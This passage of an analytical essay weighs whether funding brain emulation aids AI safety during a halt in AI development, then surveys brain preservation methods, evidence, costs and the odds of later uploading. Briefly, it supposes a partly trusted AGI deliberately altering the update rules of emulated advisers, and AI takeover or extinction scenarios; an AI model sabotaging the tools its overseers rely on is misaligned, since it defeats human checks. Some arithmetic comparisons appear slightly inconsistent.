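If the halt is very fragile, it will almost certainly collapse before the emulations are ready, with or without the extra speed. If it is very stable, they will almost certainly be ready in time anyway. Extra speed helps most between these extremes, when h = 1/T and the average halt lasts exactly as long as the work. The memo sets T at 12 months and estimates that $100 million would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. The largest possible gain is then

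Δ ÷ (e × T) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The chance that emulations arrive in time rises from 36.8% to 37.7%. The same formula gives these results for other halts:

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7 points |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points |
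| 20 years | 95% | 0.1 points |

Since a real halt is unlikely to have the ideal length, the memo uses a gain of 0.3%. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance of a halt if they are, and a cut of ten percentage points in existential risk if they arrive in time:

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

A $100 million investment lowers the risk of catastrophe by three in a million. If the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone, that saves about 25,000 lives on average, at $4,000 each. Few hospitals could save lives so cheaply, but the author expects spending on existential risk to achieve more than this and concludes that the investment is probably not worthwhile.

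The same money might also bring AGI forward by 0.8 days, which makes the result look worse. Suppose the risk from AGI is 20% and a year of safety research would reduce it by two percentage points. Losing 0.8 days of that research would add about 0.004 points to the risk, roughly fifteen times the 0.0003 points that the emulations would remove. The memo calls the speed-up negligible, but the benefit it calculates is smaller than this added risk. They would be equal if a year of research reduced the risk by only about 0.14 points.

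### Changing the assumptions

The memo's figure of 0.3 months is little more than a guess. If AGI is five years away, the author expects the whole field to spend $250 million by then and save one month. An extra $100 million would be about 29% of the new total, so the author credits it with about 0.3 months. By the same method, $10 million would save only about 0.04 months. The author instead assigns it 0.15 months without explaining why, and this is the main reason a small grant looks five times as cost-effective as a large one. Elsewhere, the author expects even a billion dollars to have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because laboratories could not hire and train people fast enough. By that standard, 0.3 months is too high.

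The timing of the halt matters more. The memo sets T at only 12 months on the assumption that AI systems close to AGI will do most of the research, which would also make earlier human work nearly worthless. If governments stopped AI well before AGI, people would have to do the research themselves. If that took 22 years, in line with Schons's optimistic date, and early funding saved two of them, the largest possible gain would be 2 ÷ (2.718 × 22), or about 3.3%. That maximum requires the halt to have an expected length of 22 years. If its expected length were five years, it would have only about a 1% chance of lasting long enough.

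Real agreements also don't collapse at a constant rate. Governments might be most tempted to leave in the first few months, or whenever a treaty came up for renewal. They could also become more willing to stay if emulation research were making progress. If that halved the monthly chance of collapse, so that the average halt lasted two years instead of one, the chance of success would rise from 37% to 61%. That increase is about 26 times the gain from finishing nine days sooner, so it might be more effective to fund inspectors and diplomats than microscopes.

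The estimated benefit of emulations is proportional to the guessed probabilities. Someone who guesses a 50% chance that emulations would be useful and a 30% chance of a halt gets a benefit 15 times as large. No existing data can show which guesses are better.

The memo leaves out the benefit that matters most to people who want to be uploaded, which is getting uploading sooner. About 1.5 million people die every nine days, so if the first upload and everything after it came nine days sooner, roughly that many more people could live to use the technology. That is about 60 times the 25,000 lives from the safety calculation. Most of this benefit would disappear if AI cured ageing first, or if a shortage of microscopes held uploading back anyway. Still, early brain research looks more useful for bringing uploading forward than for preventing a catastrophe.

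### What would make each side right

Building emulations first would make survival likelier if the world stopped AI development for decades and kept discoveries about the brain from AI developers. Researchers could then observe emulated animals, and later emulated people, for years before trusting them with anything important. The emulated researchers would also have to be better at making AI safe than living people with ordinary software, which is far from obvious at a cost of $8,000 an hour or more.

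If AGI arrives around 2030 and nobody stops it, the sceptics will be right whatever emulations might have valued, because no emulations will exist by then.

A halt could also begin after AGI but before superintelligence. Salamon mentions the possibility that a partly controlled AGI could build the first emulations, which would then help to design a safer successor. This is close to the world in the memo's model, and it is the most plausible way for emulations to arrive in time. But people would want emulated advisers because they did not fully trust the AI, and the same AI would have worked out the update rules that the advisers run on. Human experts would have to check its work, and a mistake or a deliberate change might take a year to show.

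## Could brain preservation carry people who die too early?

Someone who dies in 2040 might still be uploaded in 2073 if technicians stop her brain's decay soon enough and its finest structure lasts until somebody can scan it. Nobody has yet revived or uploaded a preserved person. How much of that structure survives depends on the preservation method, and probably even more on how many minutes pass between death and the start of the procedure.

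### Fixing, cooling, or both

Chemical fixation is the standard method in laboratories that map brains. Technicians pump aldehydes, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, through the blood vessels. The chemicals link proteins to each other, which holds each cell's structure in place and stops decay almost at once. They also kill the tissue by current medical standards, but a scan would destroy it anyway. A fixed brain lasts for weeks at room temperature and can keep its shape for decades in a jar of fluid. However, Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that antibodies gradually stop recognising some of its molecules. Technicians would probably need those antibodies to find receptors, so after fifty years they might be able to trace the brain's wiring but not recover some of its chemistry.

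Conventional cryonics relies on cold instead. Simple freezing would fill the brain with ice crystals that tear it apart, so technicians replace the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. Below about −135°C the liquid sets like glass without forming ice, and the body then goes into liquid nitrogen at −196°C. But water leaves the brain faster than the cryoprotectant can enter, so the brain shrinks and loses at least half its weight. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, an analysis by the preservation researcher Andrew McKenzie, explains that this makes the results hard to judge because, although synapses are visible under an electron microscope, the tissue is packed too tightly for anyone to trace a single nerve fibre through it.

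The third method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, combines the other two. Technicians fix the tissue first, which stops it decaying, so they can add the cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid the shrinkage. Aurelia Song, who founded the preservation company Nectome, developed the method in 2015 with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. Nectome plans to store people at about −30°C, which ordinary industrial freezers can reach.

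### What survives in animals

The combined method has the best evidence. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 to challenge cryonics companies to prove their claims, and it offered a $100,000 prize. To win, an entrant had to preserve the connectome of a large mammal's whole brain, according to the foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*. Song (2026) describes the test in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces himself at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded her the prize.

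This is strong evidence that the wiring of a pig's brain can survive preservation, although the judges could sample only a tiny part of the brain. But Song began the procedure while the animals were unconscious and their hearts were still beating. The law does not allow that with people, even those who are dying and ask for it.

Cooling without fixation has not passed the same test. In the rabbit experiments that McKenzie reviews, Fahy's team partly reversed the shrinkage by washing out some of the cryoprotectant, and the neurons looked much more normal. When they washed out more, some neurons burst. The team says it has solved this problem, but it has not published the data.

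### The minutes after death

Once the heart stops, the cells lining the brain's smallest blood vessels swell and blood clumps inside the vessels. Fluid can no longer get through, so preservatives delivered through those vessels miss parts of the brain. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of this problem in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* In one set of rabbits, a dye reached the whole brain if researchers injected it less than five minutes after blood flow stopped. After 15 minutes it missed about half the brain, and after 30 minutes about 60%.

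Across all 60 studies the pattern is much messier. After 15 minutes, the share of the brain that the dye reached ranged from about 5% to 90%, so Kalfus and colleagues found no sharp cut-off. Preparation also helps. In rabbits that received a sugar solution before 15 minutes without blood flow, the unfilled area fell from 51% to 1.5%. (All the reviewers work for organisations that offer preservation, though those organisations disagree about how long the window is.)

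Nectome aims to start within 12 minutes, a limit Song based on experiments on rats. Its procedure adds a blood thinner before death and very fast surgery afterwards. Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was considering an investment, watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart had stopped. She kept half the brain at −32°C overnight and the other half in an oven at 60°C. Critch picked slices from both halves at random and, after consulting neuroscientists, judged them equally well preserved and traceable.

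Nectome successfully preserved pig brains after a delay of 13.8 minutes but failed after delays of 18.3 and 22.8 minutes. A commenter on the company's launch post, *Less Dead*, objected that the study had only five pigs and blamed two failures on misplaced tubes. If that is right, the results provide little evidence of where the time limit lies.

The results in humans are worse. The best-preserved whole human brain that Song has seen belonged to a man of 46 who died of a motor neurone disease, and she began preserving it about 90 minutes after his death. Some regions received no preservative. Hayworth looked at images from a region that did receive it and thought the neurons could not be traced. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (2026) reports on a woman whose brain went into fixative about 20 hours after she died. Synapses were still recognisable, but the tissue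 around them was full of holes.

Some supporters of cryonics think damage like this may not be final. *Reading the Unreadable* sets out an argument by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who compares a damaged brain to a message in code. Codebreakers can often recover a message because language is so repetitive, and a future technology might work out the original structure of a brain from its remains. That could well work for a torn membrane. But encryption is designed to keep the whole message, and decay can lose parts of it. If two different memories would leave the same debris, no technology could tell which one had been there.

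### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Brain preservation can work only if memories survive without continuous brain activity, and they probably do. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) points to an operation in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients wake with long-term memories and personality largely intact. Worms that had learned a behaviour before researchers froze them still showed it after thawing, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), although one of the paper's authors ran that experiment and nobody has independently repeated it.

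In the survey of 312 neuroscientists that produced the 2125 date for human emulation, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about preserved brains. They told respondents to assume that the combined method had worked perfectly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that at least some long-term memories could in theory be read from such a brain, and a 40% chance that somebody could build an emulation from it. The estimate for emulation rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of the animal's brain cells while it was alive. The 40% estimate is more relevant to people, because implants can record only a minute fraction of the neurons in a human brain.

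Answers to the question about memories clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may have believed something close to the median of 40%. About 70% agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the brain's wiring and the strength of its connections, so much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a static snapshot of the brain is enough. Respondents who rated themselves experts on memory were not clearly more or less hopeful than the others.

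Doctors are more sceptical. For *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 through Sermo, a website for verified medical staff. They asked the physicians to imagine an elderly patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with biopsies showing that the brain was intact down to the synapses. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. Asked about revival in general, 28% found it plausible that it would eventually be possible and 47% found it implausible.

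The invitation named the subject, so people interested in it may have been more likely to answer. Two of the three researchers work for organisations with an interest in preservation. Most doctors know little about how brains store memories, and their opinions on what should be allowed may matter more. About 71% would allow a blood thinner for a dying patient who wanted preservation, and 12% would not. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44% would let the procedure begin after they lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, while 29% would not. A law allowing this earlier start would remove most of the delay that ruins human brains.

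### Prices and numbers

Max Harms, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, visited Nectome in March 2026 and compared it with its rivals. The table's figures come from Harms, in *Nectome*, except the Cryonics Institute's, which come from Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*.

| Provider | Method | Price | People preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor, Arizona | Cooling without ice | $80,000 (head) or $200,000 (body) | About 250 |
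| Cryonics Institute, Michigan | Cooling without ice | $28,000–$45,000 | More than 250 |
| Sparks Brain Preservation, Oregon | Fixation, with or without deep cooling | $36,000–$59,000 | 21 |
| Nectome, Oregon | Fixation and cryoprotectant | $250,000 | None |

Tomorrow Bio, in Europe, charges about $220,000 plus membership fees. Nectome confirmed in its launch post that it had not preserved anybody, and in October Costandi reported that its service was still unavailable. Thousands of people worldwide have signed up for preservation, but Harms is almost certain that providers preserve fewer than 50 people a year, which is fewer than one in a million deaths.

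Most of those 50 probably fare badly. Harms is 90% confident that most cryonics clients wait more than a day after legal death to be preserved. Nectome avoids the delay by accepting only scheduled deaths. The woman with the failing heart would have to travel to Oregon, find two doctors who agreed that she had less than six months to live, and wait 15 days for a prescription. After she drank the drug, an hour or more might pass before a nurse could declare her dead, and nobody knows how much harm her brain would suffer in that time. If she had a heart attack at home first, Nectome would not take her.

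A much larger programme might be affordable. At the Cryonics Institute's lowest price, preserving all 62 million people who die in a year would cost about $1.7 trillion, or 1.5% of world output. That price does not include a team waiting at the bedside.

### From storage to an upload

A preserved person reaches uploading only if four things go right:

chance of upload = Q × I × S × W.

Q is the chance of a good preservation and I the chance that a well-preserved brain holds enough information. S is the chance that storage lasts until uploading arrives, and W the chance that somebody is then willing and able to do the work. Suppose that Q is 60% for a scheduled death and that I is the neuroscientists' 40%. Storage can fail because a company goes bankrupt, as several early cryonics firms did, or because a government bans it. If the risk of that is 0.5% a year, S is about 80% by 2073. With a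 guess of 60% for W, the result is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 11.5%.

An AI catastrophe would lower both S and W. Liquid nitrogen boils away and has to be replenished, so a war or pandemic that stopped deliveries for long enough would let the bodies thaw. Fixed brains are safer because they can survive weeks without power. Nectome intends to ask its clients whether they would rather be cremated if civilization seems to be collapsing, because some people fear what an AI might do with them more than they fear death. W would fall because survivors of a collapse might lack the means to upload anyone even if they wanted to, and an AI that had taken over might be unwilling to do it. Harms points out that if AI kills everyone, the preserved people die too.

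The table uses a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that half of humanity dies, which is the middle risk level from the earlier head count.

| What AI does before 2073 | Probability | Storage lasts (S) | Somebody willing and able (W) | All three multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 85% | 80% | 60% | 40.8% |
| Kills half of humanity | 5% | 50% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Kills everyone | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

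The last column adds up to 41.8%. Multiplying that by Q and I gives a 10% chance of being uploaded, down from 11.5%. If a fifth of the futures without a catastrophe also ended in a bloodless takeover by an AI with no interest in preserved brains, the chance would fall to about 8%.

The other two factors matter more. The 10% estimate becomes either 2.5% or 19% if we replace the neuroscientists' median with one of their two clusters of opinion. The estimate drops below 1% if Q is only 5%, which may be too high for somebody who lay at room temperature for a day. At that rate, about four of the roughly 500 people in storage today would ever be uploaded.

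These averages don't show that the risk is shared. Whether a still brain holds enough information is presumably a fact about human brains in general, so I = 40% means there is a 40% chance that the method can work for nearly everyone, not that it will work for 40% of people.

Preserved people therefore add almost nothing to the number of people alive today who would reach mind uploading. Even if the number of cases grew by 8.5% a year, close to the field's past rate, providers would preserve only about 27,000 more people by 2073. If each had a 10% chance of being uploaded, about 2,700 would be, compared with 3.8 billion people alive today who would still be living then.

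Widespread preservation would make more difference, especially if uploading came late. Few preserved people would be lost each year, so if uploading arrived in 2125 instead of 2073, a preserved person's chance of being uploaded would fall only from 10% to about 8%. If technicians preserved one in ten of the people alive today as they died, the expected number uploaded in 2125 would be more than 60 million, compared with the 45 million of today's people who would still be alive then. Preservation would also ease the shortage of microscopes, because people who died after the first upload could wait in a freezer until a microscope was free.

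### Would preservation make it easier to wait?

In 2026, several supporters of preservation argued that it could make AI safer. The case for launching AI early rests on the deaths that would occur during a delay. Preservation might make those deaths less final, so people would have less reason to hurry. Harms hopes it will give people a safe way to act on their dread of death, instead of recklessly racing to build AI. And anyone who expects superintelligence to reverse ageing in a living body can hardly rule out that it could read a well-preserved brain, which may be easier.

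Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence leaves out preservation, but it is easy to add by counting each preserved person as only part of a death. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and 0.75% of people die annually, the best wait without preservation is about 11 years. If everyone who died were preserved and had a 10% chance of being uploaded after a successful launch, the best wait would be about 12 years. With a 50% chance, it would be about 18. Preservation is therefore a sound reason in principle to wait longer, but at today's odds even universal preservation would justify only one extra year.

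Hardly anybody arranges to be preserved. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that, of 1,487 respondents, 20% were interested in signing up and 6% had decided to be cryopreserved. If 6% of the roughly three million Americans who die each year were cryopreserved, that would be 180,000 people a year. Price and distance partly explain why the actual number is so much lower, and Harms notes that the older providers spend almost nothing on advertising. Song expects thousands of preservations a year within a few years. Harms bought two discount cards from Song's company but is 94% confident that Song's forecast is wrong.

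Fear of death may not be what drives AI companies. Most of their leaders are middle-aged, with decades of life ahead of them, and money and power are likelier motives. Sam Altman's case does not suggest that the hope of preservation makes people cautious, though one man's deposit on a service that did not exist proves little. He paid $10,000 to join Nectome's waiting list in 2018 and has since led OpenAI through the fastest years of the AI race.

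Brain preservation could still weaken the public case for developing AI quickly, whatever the companies' real motives. A government that wanted to slow AI down could offer preservation to dying patients. This offer probably wouldn't persuade many voters until researchers had read a memory from a preserved animal's brain, which nobody has done.
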